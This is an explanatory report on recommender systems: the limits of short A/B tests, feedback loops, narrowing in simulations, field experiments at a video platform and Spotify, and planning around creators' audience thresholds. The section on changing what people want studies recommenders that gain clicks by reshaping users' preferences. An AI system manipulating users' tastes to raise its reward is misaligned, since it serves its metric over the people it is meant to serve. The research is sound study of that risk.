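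A two-month version of the Pandora experiment would have correctly shown that additional ads do harm, but it would have seriously understated how much. If more ads bring in money at once and drive listeners away slowly, a company that knows ads drive listeners away but underestimates how many will leave can choose to run too many.

### How often the sign changes

The largest published check of whether short-term data predict longer-term outcomes is a Netflix study, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalysed tests of personalisation algorithms with 1,098 arms in total. An arm is a new version that a test compares with the existing product. For each arm, they used data from the first 14 days to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured average.

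They assumed that Netflix would launch an arm if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The two-week prediction and the two-month measurement then led to the same decision about 95% of the time. The prediction picked out 65% of the arms that deserved a launch at two months, and 79% of its picks were correct. Taken together, these percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 arms:

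| | Launch at two months | No launch at two months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at two weeks | 62 | 17 |
| No launch at two weeks | 34 | 887 |

Most of the agreement comes from arms that a team would reject at both two weeks and two months. A team that rejected every arm without looking at any data would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time, so 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the errors are arms that deserved a launch but did not look good enough after two weeks.

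In the same tests, the two-week prediction never favoured launching an arm that proved significantly harmful at two months. About 21% of arms had a significant effect, good or bad, at two months. If about 10% were beneficial, as the table implies, then about 11%, or around 120 arms, were harmful. If these arms were independent, finding no such reversals among 120 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Arms in the same test share a control group and often test similar ideas, so the real uncertainty is greater.

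Microsoft had reported a similar result in 2012. Its researchers could not find an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became a significant effect in the other. This is a strict test for a reversal, because it excludes gains that fade to nothing and losses too small to detect. Google has also found that short-run effects usually have the same sign as long-run effects.

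In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues described a workshop of 26 experts, who mostly agreed that reversals are rare. The experts suspected that reversals are overrepresented in the public literature because they are more interesting than ordinary results. They named three areas where reversals are more common: changes to quality or relevance signals (which covers Facebook's clickbait and YouTube's tabloid-style videos), aggressive selling in games, and pricing tests on platforms where people book in advance.

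The experts did not quantify "rare". Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Their workshop paper is not fully independent of the Netflix study. Two of the five Netflix authors contributed to it, and it cites the Netflix tests in support of its conclusion.

Changes in the size of an effect are better documented. In a Pinterest experiment that lasted more than a year, a badge raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. At YouTube, a more varied selection of videos on the home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and this effect grew over more than four months. In both cases, a short test would have identified the better version but given a poor estimate of its long-run effect.

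### Why the record may miss reversals

Two months can be too short to show some of these effects. Suppose a change raises activity by 1% at first, but the effect then moves towards a loss of 1%, covering half the remaining distance each month. The effect turns negative after 30 days. By day 63, activity is about 0.5% below normal, but the average effect over all 63 days is still a gain of about 0.05%. In a comparison like the one at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would agree because both are positive, although the effect over the following year would be negative.

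The Netflix average also includes the 14 days that the prediction was based on, which make up more than a fifth of the period, so the two are bound to agree somewhat. Netflix is also unlikely to see the kind of reversal that Facebook found, because it licenses or commissions its films and series and so does not have a constant supply of clickbait from strangers to recommend.

Few tests elsewhere run long enough to fill this gap. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, but these are exceptions among the thousands of tests a large platform runs each year. The long tests are also not a random selection. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, especially if it is clearly bad, and they tend to reserve long holdouts for the most important changes because holdouts are expensive to maintain.

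This selection can hide reversals of both kinds. Most teams will abandon a change that loses engagement for three weeks, even if it would have gained engagement later. If a change gains engagement first and loses it later, the company is likely to launch it to everyone. Unless the company keeps a holdout, it then has no comparison group, and it will find it difficult to tell whether the later decline came from that change, a new competitor, the season or other changes launched since.

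Reversals could also be rare among all tests and still matter for the changes a company adopts. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, and 80 look good enough to launch after two weeks. If 10 of the 1,000 gain early and lose later, all 10 will be among the 80. Only 1% of all tests would then reverse, but one launch in eight would do harm. The Netflix data suggest that this did not happen there within two months, but no one has published a comparable check for a social media feed over a year.

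Feeds may be more exposed to the problem. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality, and that the pattern was large enough to cause important problems in ranking. A 2019 analysis at Facebook found the same pattern using the company's own quality scores. A team that repeatedly launches whatever raises engagement in such a feed will tend to favour lower quality unless its ranking formula or launch rules count quality separately. The workshop's experts also said that reversals are more common with quality signals.

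Most of these experiments measure only what happens to viewers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* notes that the 2020 Meta study could not capture how a ranking algorithm changes what people post. Kalra's experiment has the same limitation, because random feeds reached only 1% of users and creators had almost no reason to change what they made. If the whole platform had switched to random feeds, creators could no longer have won a larger audience by learning what the algorithm favoured, and after a few months viewers might have been choosing from quite different material.

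Outsiders cannot check most of the reversals. Both YouTube results come from statements by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, and the notification result comes from Meta's analytics blog. In each account, the company accepted a short-term loss for the sake of its users and eventually did better. Companies have obvious reasons to publish such stories and few reasons to publish ones in which clickbait kept performing better. Facebook's quality holdout is more persuasive in this respect because its one-month figures come from a leaked internal document. The two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

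Much of this evidence is also old. YouTube's change of goal and Microsoft's search for reversals both date from 2012, and Google's advertising study dates from 2015. Even the Meta study covers feeds from 2020. People may react to clickbait and unwanted alerts much as they did then, but the size and timing of the effects could easily have changed as the products changed.

Long experiments are also harder to interpret because the product being compared with the holdout rarely stays the same. Twitter used differences between its chronological and ranked groups to improve the ranked timeline, so by 2021 the experiment was measuring the combined effect of five years of changes. Facebook's ranking presumably also changed during the two years of its quality holdout, which makes it hard to attribute the eventual loss to the signals that were missing at the start.

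Sigerson and colleagues point out that this can happen even if engineers make no changes, because many algorithms keep learning from the data they collect. Twitter trained its ranking models on behaviour in the ranked group and across most of the platform, but left out the chronological group. The models therefore learned mainly from people whose timelines earlier versions had ranked.

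## Do recommendation systems learn from behaviour they caused?

Any recommender, including Twitter's ranking models, can only record how people react to what it shows them, so its training data depends heavily on its past recommendations. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's outputs change behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. The loop can narrow what people choose and leave strong interests undiscovered. Whether the loop also drives people away is harder to establish, and much of the evidence comes from simulations.

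### How the loop works

The system shows a user some items. The user clicks on a few and ignores the rest, and the platform logs these reactions. It then retrains the model on the log, and the retrained model chooses what to show next.

The log contains reactions only to items that the user saw. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls the resulting distortion exposure bias. A user who didn't click on an item may have disliked it or may never have seen it. Position also distorts the data, because items near the top of a list get more attention whether or not they deserve it.

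Suppose a video app estimates that a user will finish 30% of cooking clips and 20% of chess clips. The cooking estimate is right, but the user would actually finish 60% of chess clips. A myopic policy shows only cooking. After 1,000 clips, the app has a precise estimate for cooking and still no evidence about chess. Showing ten chess clips would probably reveal the mistake. A user who finishes 60% of chess clips has a 95% chance of finishing at least four of the ten, compared with 12% for a user who finishes 20%.

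Underestimates of a user's interest can last much longer than overestimates. If an app overestimates a user's interest in chess, it shows chess clips, the user skips most of them, and the estimate falls. If it underestimates that interest, it shows few chess clips and gets little evidence of the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing some items partly to find out whether people like them. This reduces engagement somewhat at first, but it also gives new creators a chance to find an audience.

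The loop can also widen gaps between groups of users. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people whose tastes the model predicts badly get less relevant recommendations and engage less. They then produce less of the data that would improve their recommendations.

### What narrows in simulations

On a live platform, researchers see choices that past recommendations have influenced, and they don't know what people would have chosen without those recommendations. In a simulation, researchers set everyone's true tastes, so they can measure how far the recommendations lead people away from those tastes.

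*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item based on its expected value and its position in the list. An item in tenth position had to look more than six times as valuable as the first item for a user to choose it.

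The researchers tested four common methods. One recommended whatever was popular, one matched items' attributes to a user's past choices, and one relied on the choices of the user's friends. The fourth, matrix factorisation, inferred hidden patterns of taste from all users' behaviour. For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one that knew each user's true tastes. They either trained each method once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it every round from 10 to 100.

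Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's choices became by dividing the number of items that two users had both chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each chosen 100 items and have 50 in common, their overlap is 50/150, or one-third. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore measured how far the overlap exceeded what the ideal recommender produced.

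After one round of training, the overlap between similar users rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value. Users who did worst compared with the ideal recommender generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. They probably include people with unusual tastes, whom the system grouped with others unlike them.

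*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a general tool for such simulations, repeated the experiment without using the original code. It ran 400 trials per method instead of ten and found a similar pattern, although the numbers did not match exactly. The original result therefore probably did not come from a programming error or chance. But the replication took its parameters and its assumptions about user behaviour from Chaney and colleagues, so it could not test whether real people behave that way.

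The simulation assumes that users' tastes never change, so it can show people making poorer choices but not coming to want different things. Users choose exactly one item in every round and cannot leave, so neither engagement nor retention can fall. They also know about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so position in the list is the main thing that can lead them to a worse item. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other versions of the position effect, but the ranking would do little harm to a user who ignored it altogether.

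"Narrowing" can mean that each person's choices become less varied or that the group's choices do. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person's choices become more varied, but the group's choices become less varied. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they simulated repeated retraining with data from Amazon. Individual purchases became more diverse while demand concentrated on a few popular products. Only some of the algorithms made users' purchases increasingly alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that modelling choices strongly affect the results of such simulations.

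### A campaign that told people to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily active users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

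The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking formula added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep-reminder videos. The bonus ended as soon as one of these videos appeared in a user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users, all of whom had been active on the first day.

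During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages cover the whole treatment group, but only 18.5% of that group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the extra people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%. Luo and colleagues describe the effects as unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

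The increase also outlasted the campaign. The estimates below use weekly data, so the values for the campaign week differ slightly from the daily estimates above.

| Week | Change in total use | Change in late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 week later | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 weeks later | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 weeks later | No clear effect | +3.6% |

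The late-night effect is clear every week. After the campaign, the weekly effect on total use is only slightly larger than its margin of error, and it is no longer detectable from the seventh week.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to forced exploration. In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related entertainment, so it rarely showed them such videos and collected little evidence that its estimate was wrong. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded well, and the system changed their later recommendations.

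Their formal model shows why ordinary data might not have been enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the ideal share of a certain kind of video in someone's feed is 0.9, and the system's estimate is 0.5. The quality of the match is 1 minus the squared gap between the ideal and actual shares, or 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Changing the recommendations carries a penalty, so the system does so only if its estimate moves by more than 0.1. Routine data move the estimate to 0.54, so the feed stays the same. The stronger evidence from the campaign moves the estimate to 0.7, and the system changes the feed. The match improves to 0.96 and stays there after the campaign ends.

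Several findings support this account. The mix of videos in treated users' feeds stayed different for the next eight weeks. The kinds of video that celebrity fans had often seen before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video recommender, did not change, so people had probably not just become more attached to the platform. Curiosity about the reminders should have faded once they disappeared, so it probably does not explain the lasting change either.

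People watched a larger share of almost every kind of video in their feeds, and the increase was not clearly related to how close the content was to celebrity entertainment. If the celebrity clips had worked like advertisements for similar content, we would expect an increase for celebrity-related videos but not for unrelated ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

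Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in treated users' feeds was only 0.6% higher than in the control group's, or roughly 2.04% of videos instead of 2.03%. The share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher. This is odd if the system had mainly discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, though it may have learned something broader about entertainment. Under the model, the system should also learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

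The time of day could also explain part of what happened after the sleep reminder, though not why the reminder kept people up in the first place. The platform ranks videos partly by time of day, so people who stay up later may see a different mix even if the system has learned nothing new about them. They may also be less selective at 3 a.m., which would explain why they watched more of everything. A week of late nights could then become a habit that fades slowly.

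The researchers could not observe the system's learning directly, so they inferred it from the feeds. A cleaner test would divide the treated users in two and keep the campaign data out of the model's training for one half. If the effects lasted equally long in both halves, the system's learning could not be why they lasted. The existing comparison may also understate the effect, because treated and control users share parts of the same model, so anything it learned from one group could have changed the other group's feed.

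The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Use went up in this experiment, so it does not show that the feedback loop drives users away. If Luo and colleagues are right, the loop had been reducing engagement on the platform by hiding what some users liked. The researchers did not measure sleep or satisfaction, so the extra viewing may have been good or bad for those users. The result also complicates A/B tests, because a test may measure both people's reaction to a change and what the system learns from that reaction.

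### Podcast recommendations that could not learn

An earlier experiment at Spotify tested how recommendations affect what people listen to. For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" on the home page of about 850,000 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Holtz and colleagues compared a group that saw ten podcasts picked by a model from their music history with a group that saw the ten most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations beforehand, so they were not updated in response to what people played during the experiment.

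Personalisation increased the number of people who streamed a podcast by 36% and the number of streams per user by 29%, but it reduced the variety of each listener's podcasts. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all of a person's listening falls into one category and rises as the listening spreads evenly over more categories. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. Personalisation also changed who became a listener, but a method designed to correct for this gave nearly the same figure.

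However, a measure of how much listeners differed from each other rose by 6%. The simulation based on Amazon data showed the reverse pattern, with individuals becoming more varied and the group less so. Holtz and colleagues note that a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar came closer to the Amazon pattern. The direction of the effect apparently depends on the algorithm, what it replaces and whether researchers count products or topics.

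The personalised shelf also affected listening elsewhere in the app, where streams per user rose by 10%. The recommendations therefore influenced some choices that looked independent, perhaps because users searched for something similar to what they had been recommended.

Holtz and colleagues followed the users until mid-July. The effects on listening and variety shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. This suggests two weeks of personalised recommendations did not give most people lasting new tastes. But the amount of podcast content on Spotify's home page varied considerably in the following months, so the exact speed of the decline is hard to interpret.

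The contrast with the sleep campaign fits the idea that lasting effects require a system that keeps learning. Spotify's model could not update the shelf in response to what people did, whereas the video platform could keep adjusting its feed. But the products are also very different. A short-video app plays the next clip when the user swipes, while a podcast listener has to pick a programme and may spend an hour on it.

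Less variety could eventually reduce retention. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of Spotify data by Anderson and colleagues, in which people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes this loyalty, a recommender that raises streams by narrowing what people listen to could lose subscribers later. But the analysis was observational, and people who enjoy the service most may explore more of it.

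### When recommendations change what people want

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a recommender changes what people choose but not what they like. Krueger and colleagues in 2020 and Carroll and colleagues in 2022 addressed the separate worry that a system might gain reward by changing users' preferences. If a person's tastes become narrower or easier to satisfy, the system can earn more clicks without serving their original tastes any better.

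In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item usually rises a little after a click and falls a little when the user ignores it. The size of the change varies between items, and for some a click lowers interest instead. The system shows five items each round.

If the step is fairly large and we ignore random variation, an item that starts with a 62% chance of a click reaches 95% after about 430 showings, while one that starts at 38% falls to 5%. Small initial differences thus become strong likes and dislikes, which makes the system's predictions seem to have been correct from the start.

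The researchers compared five recommendation systems over 5,000 rounds. A random recommender changed the user's interests most slowly, followed by two standard algorithms that mix exploration with showing what has done well so far. A system that had perfect information about the user's current interests and always showed the favourites changed them faster. The system that changed them fastest had information about which interests would grow most with each click and chose items to match. It also collected the most clicks in the long run.

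The last two systems differ mainly in their time horizon. The first picks whatever the user is most likely to click on now, while the second gives up some early clicks to build interests that will lead to more clicks later. Maximising immediate clicks can therefore change tastes as a side effect, but only maximising over a longer horizon favours items because they change tastes.

Suppose a feed can show science clips, which a user watches 60% of the time, or celebrity gossip. The user watches only 40% of gossip clips at first, but each one shown raises that chance by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. A myopic policy, which considers only the next clip, chooses science. With a discount factor of 0.5, always showing science still gives the higher expected discounted number of clips watched, 1.2 compared with 0.99 for gossip. With a discount factor of 0.9, gossip gives 7.7 and science gives 6.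 The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.71. Real tastes would presumably change more slowly, so a system would need a longer horizon to choose gossip.

In the opening example, a longer horizon made the feed drop misleading clips because they drove users away. In this case, it makes the feed promote gossip because gossip makes the user easier to please. Retention might even improve, and it is hard to tell whether the user is worse off. People often learn to enjoy things through repeated exposure, and a user who now loves gossip may be glad of the change even if they would have disliked the idea beforehand.

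According to De Pasquale and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to pursue long-run reward are largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. But a company could create a similar incentive without them by repeatedly keeping whichever version of its feed raised daily use over several months. It would then also tend to keep versions that made users easier to please, even if no one intended this.

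Jiang and colleagues demonstrated these effects only with simulated users, and the results follow largely from how they defined interest. In their model, interest can grow without limit, and users never get bored with an item they keep clicking on. The researchers acknowledge that we usually don't know how real interests change. They show that a steady supply of new items can prevent runaway change if the system limits how often it shows each one. Random exploration is less reliable, because it can help the system find the items that change interests fastest. The Spotify and sleep-reminder experiments measured behaviour, not preferences, so neither can show whether people's tastes changed.

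Users may also notice the influence and resist it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and +1. After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, current opinion and the recommended content:

new opinion = α × original + β × current + (1 − α − β) × content

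Suppose a user's opinion starts at −1 and they keep clicking on content at +1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, their opinion settles at 0, halfway between the two. If they then stop clicking, the content drops out of the formula and their opinion moves back towards −1, reaching about −0.67 after one skipped item and −0.89 after two.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that, in their model, people who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion. People who cut back only when their opinion has moved too far can keep the change within a limit they choose while still using the platform. A platform that tried to shift opinions could therefore lose engagement from users who noticed. This protection depends on people being able to tell how far their views have moved, and on the assumption that they drift back toward their original opinion when they stop clicking. Someone who welcomed their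 new opinion would also have no reason to cut back. The model uses no data from real users.

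## Why might creators leave when every user gets the best available match?

The examples so far have assumed that creators keep producing however few people watch. But many creators need an audience, either because they earn money from it or because they lose interest without one. A creator's viability threshold is the smallest audience at which they keep producing. If a platform always shows users their favourite creators, some creators may fall below this threshold and quit, and the users who relied on them then get something worse or nothing.

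### Two creators and a hundred users

Suppose 100 people open an app once a week, and the app shows each of them one creator. Ninety mainstream users value creator A at 1.0 and creator B at 0.95. The other 10, who have niche tastes, value B at 1.0 and get nothing from A. B needs 20 views a week to stay, and A needs far fewer than 80.

If everyone gets their favourite, B has only 10 views in the first week and quits. The niche users then have no reason to open the app, so they leave too. The platform could instead send 10 of the mainstream users to B, which would give B exactly 20 views:

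| | Total value when everyone gets their favourite | Total value when 10 mainstream users see B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Each later week | 90 | 99.5 |
| Total over 10 weeks | 910 | 995 |

Each week, keeping B lowers total user reward by 0.5 and prevents a loss of 10. The platform could rotate which mainstream users see B, so that each sees it about one week in nine and gives up 0.05 that week. A myopic policy would still refuse to do this, but any discount factor above 0.05 justifies it.

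Supporting a creator is not always worthwhile. If mainstream users valued B at 0.5 and B needed 40 views, the platform would have to redirect 30 of them to B, and they would lose a total of 15 a week. The platform would then do better to let B and the niche users leave.

A company running an ordinary A/B test would probably reject the better policy in the original example. Suppose it tries the policy on half the users, 45 mainstream and 5 niche, and sends 5 of the mainstream users to B. B gets 10 views from the test group and 5 from the other group, which is too few, so B quits and both groups lose their niche users. The test shows a small loss in the first week, 49.75 compared with 50, and no difference afterwards. The benefit appears only when the company applies the policy widely enough to keep B.

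### Planning around creators' thresholds

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) turns this kind of planning into a general optimisation problem. In its model, users send queries, such as a search or a request for a new video, and the platform matches each query to a creator. At the end of each period, any creator whose engagement is below their threshold leaves for good. Users never leave. The platform aims to maximise users' total value per period in the long run.

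Let n(q) be the number of queries of type q in a period, r(q,c) the value to the user of matching such a query to creator c, and x(q,c) the share of these queries that the platform sends to c. In the simplest version, the platform chooses the shares that maximise:

Σ n(q) × r(q,c) × x(q,c)

The sum covers all queries and creators. The plan must also satisfy a condition for every creator c that it uses at all, where ν(c) is that creator's threshold and the sum covers all queries:

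Σ n(q) × x(q,c) ≥ ν(c)

This condition rules out any plan that relies on a creator who would leave under that plan. The platform can therefore repeat its plan every period. Mladenov and colleagues show that no plan that changes over time can do better in the long run, although one might do better for a while. Their argument assumes that the platform predicts the number of queries of each type exactly.

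The platform has to consider creators together, because giving one creator more viewers can leave another with too few. In one of the paper's examples, three creators stand in a row and each needs two viewers to stay. The creator on the right has only one. Moving a viewer there from the middle creator leaves the middle creator one short, so the platform also has to move a viewer from the left creator to the middle one. Both viewers like their two nearest creators almost equally. Moving them keeps total value close to 10 per period, whereas matching everyone to their favourite creator reduces it to about 8.

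The hard part is deciding which creators to keep, because 50 creators allow about a quadrillion combinations. Once the platform has chosen a set, standard methods can find the best matching quickly. One approach to choosing the set repeatedly adds the creator who brings the largest gain. This works reasonably well because an extra creator adds less when users already have more to choose from. Mladenov and colleagues prove that a plan worth at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible value can always be found in a practical amount of time. For their main experiments they used a faster method, which first lets the computer keep fractions of creators, making the problem easy to solve, and then rounds each fraction to keep or drop.

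The simulations used to test this method represent users and creators as points on a map of topics. A user gets more value from a closer creator, and a distance of zero is a perfect match. In the skewed version, a few topics attract many users, while niche topics have few but loyal ones.

| Distribution of tastes | Matching | Average user value | Surviving creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
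| Even | Planned | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Planned | −3.40 | 42.0 |

When users' tastes were skewed, planning kept 22% more creators, even though it optimized only for value to users. It also closed about 40% of the gap between the average value users received and the value of a perfect match.

The researchers found the same pattern when they derived tastes from real film ratings and from a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter. These data make the tastes more realistic but provide no evidence about when creators leave, because the researchers chose the threshold themselves and gave every creator the same one. The film version also treats each film as a creator, although a film cannot decide to leave.

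Planning made some of the best-served users worse off. The conflict was milder when extra recommendations mattered less to users. The largest loss for any one user, compared with a system built entirely around that person, was about 60% of average user value when each recommendation in a period counted fully. It fell to 40% when each further recommendation was worth a tenth of the one before, because the platform can then give a user their favourite first and use later recommendations to support other creators with little loss to that user. A platform can also add a penalty for the largest individual loss, which gives up some total value to protect the user who would lose most.

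### When users can leave too

In the opening example, the niche users left after B did. Mladenov and colleagues omit this step, but *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes it. In its model, the platform shows each user K creators per period, and each match has a quality between 0 and 1. A user stays only if they get K creators and every match reaches a minimum quality. A creator stays only if enough users see them, whether or not those users enjoy the content. Users and creators who leave never return.

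Huttenlocher and colleagues define "user-centric" matching as giving each user their K best matches while ignoring creators' thresholds. They prove that this policy can end with nobody on the platform, even when another policy would have kept everyone. Their proof shows how to construct such cases at any size, including one with three creators and six users.

One creator covers music, one covers sport, and one mixes the two. Two users like music, two like sport, and two like both, one leaning towards music and the other towards sport. The music and sport fans accept the specialist in their subject and the mixed creator. The two who like both accept all three but like the mixed creator best. Each user needs two creators, and each creator needs four viewers.

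| Creator | Viewers under user-centric matching | Viewers under planned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 3 | 4 |
| Mixed | 6 | 4 |
| Sport | 3 | 4 |

Under user-centric matching, the music and sport creators quit after the first period. That leaves one creator for users who each need two, so all six users leave after the second period. With the match qualities in the paper, total engagement falls from 10.5 to 4.8 and then to zero. The planned matching shows the music and sport specialists, instead of their favourite creator, to the two users with mixed tastes. Engagement starts 9% lower, at 9.6, but stays there because nobody leaves.

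In another of the paper's examples, creators are arranged along a line of topics. Under user-centric matching, a creator leaves in one period, a user in the next, and so on until only two of each remain. With 100 users and 100 creators, this would take nearly 200 periods, so a test lasting two or three periods would detect the loss of one or two creators at most.

To find out whether these were freak cases, Huttenlocher and colleagues drew users' and creators' types at random. If the number of creators grows while the number of users stays fixed, user-centric matching spreads views so thinly that its expected long-run engagement, as a share of the best possible, falls towards zero. They also studied cases where the creators' combined thresholds exactly equal the number of recommendations available. With ten creators, two dimensions of taste, and very large numbers of users, user-centric matching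 achieves on average no more than about 3% of the best possible engagement if each user needs six creators, and about 0.15% if each needs seven. (These limits assume that the best policy almost always manages to keep some people, as it did in the simulations.)

Planning is also much harder when both users and creators can leave. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in manageable time as the platform grows. Even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best result, however small, is NP-hard, whereas a 37% guarantee is possible when only creators leave.

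The proof uses a case where each user accepts exactly two creators but can watch only one, and each creator needs every user who would accept them to watch. Two creators who share a potential viewer therefore can't both survive. The platform has to find the largest group of creators who share no potential viewers, a problem already known to be computationally hard. The result covers the worst cases, so a typical platform may be easier to plan for.

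### Two practical algorithms

Huttenlocher and colleagues offer two methods that run in a reasonable time. One, Local Clustering, looks for groups of users and creators with similar tastes. If a group has enough users to support its creators and enough creators to satisfy its users, the algorithm matches them and moves on to the next group. The researchers prove that this achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible engagement, provided that every user has enough similar users and creators.

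With three dimensions of taste and a minimum match quality of 0.5, the guaranteed fraction of the best result is below 2%, although the researchers call their calculation very loose. In some cases they describe, the algorithm achieves only about a nineteenth of the best result because it looks at one neighbourhood at a time and misses matches between neighbourhoods.

Creator Ranking starts with the creators who are hardest to keep. For each creator, it counts the users who would accept that creator and still have room for another recommendation. It picks the creator with the fewest such users and, if there are enough, assigns them all to that creator. Then it recounts and repeats.

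The basic version of the algorithm can assign more viewers than necessary to the creators it processes early. Suppose two creators each need 100 viewers to stay, and each user can watch only one of them. Fifty users accept only the first creator, 50 accept only the second, and 100 accept either. The algorithm assigns 150 users to the first creator and 50 to the second, so the second leaves. An improved version can later move 50 of the users who accept either creator to the second, so both stay.

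Creator Ranking has no guarantee, but the improved version did well in simulations with six creators and ten dimensions of taste. It still did well in cases where user-centric matching did badly: when users needed more creators, or when the number of users and the creators' thresholds grew together. Meeting the thresholds in these simulations again took every available recommendation, so a platform with recommendations to spare would probably gain less from planning.

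### Which creators deserve support

No algorithm can keep every creator. If a million users each see 10 creators a day and every creator needs 5,000 views a day to stay, at most 2,000 creators can stay. A platform that wants to support small creators therefore has to choose which ones, and giving every creator the same minimum exposure can be a poor way to support them.

De Pasquale and colleagues show this with 210 users in three groups and three creators. Two groups of 100 users both value a broad creator at 0.9. A group of 10 values a niche creator at 0.9 and the broad one at only 0.2. One of the large groups also has some interest in the niche creator, at 0.4. Nobody places much value on the remaining, unpopular creator, who is worth 0.1 to the small group and nothing to anyone else. Each user sees one creator at a time, and a creator with less than about 10% of all views will probably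 leave. If we treat 10% as a firm threshold, their figures give these totals:

| Policy | Total value per period |
|---|---|
| Best matches, before anyone leaves | 189.0 |
| Best matches, after the niche and unpopular creators leave | 182.0 |
| At least 10% of views for every creator | 164.6 |
| At least 10% of views for the niche creator only | 183.5 |

The uniform minimum keeps the niche creator but is worse overall than doing nothing, because the platform has to show the unpopular creator to 21 people, nearly all of whom would rather watch someone else. If the platform supports only the niche creator, one of the large groups loses 5.5 and the small group avoids losing 7.

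De Pasquale and colleagues suggest setting each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value them. If the niche creator's 21 views set the rate, the unpopular creator would be entitled to about a third of one view. They add that low demand doesn't always justify withdrawing support, because an unpopular creator may be the only source of a particular viewpoint, and some creators improve if they get an audience early on.

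Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, work out how a platform would screen creators if it cared only about revenue. Each view brings in advertising money now and may also win the creator a follower, who pays for subscriptions or tips later. Creators differ in how well they turn views into both kinds of income, which the researchers call capability. The value of one more view for a creator is:

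capability × (1 + r/δ × followers gained per view)

Here r is the income per follower and δ is the rate at which the platform discounts future income. In the simplest version of the model, the platform sends views to whichever creator has the highest value. That value falls as the creator gains followers and has fewer people left to win over. Once it falls to the next creator's value, the platform divides views between the two.

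With one set of the paper's parameters, each extra view sent to a star of capability 2 is worth 10 to the platform at the start and 2 once the star has as many followers as they can get. A newcomer is worth supporting only if their first views are worth more than 2, which requires a capability above about 0.78. A newcomer of capability 1 qualifies but grows to only half of their potential following, because beyond that point the platform earns more by sending views back to the star.

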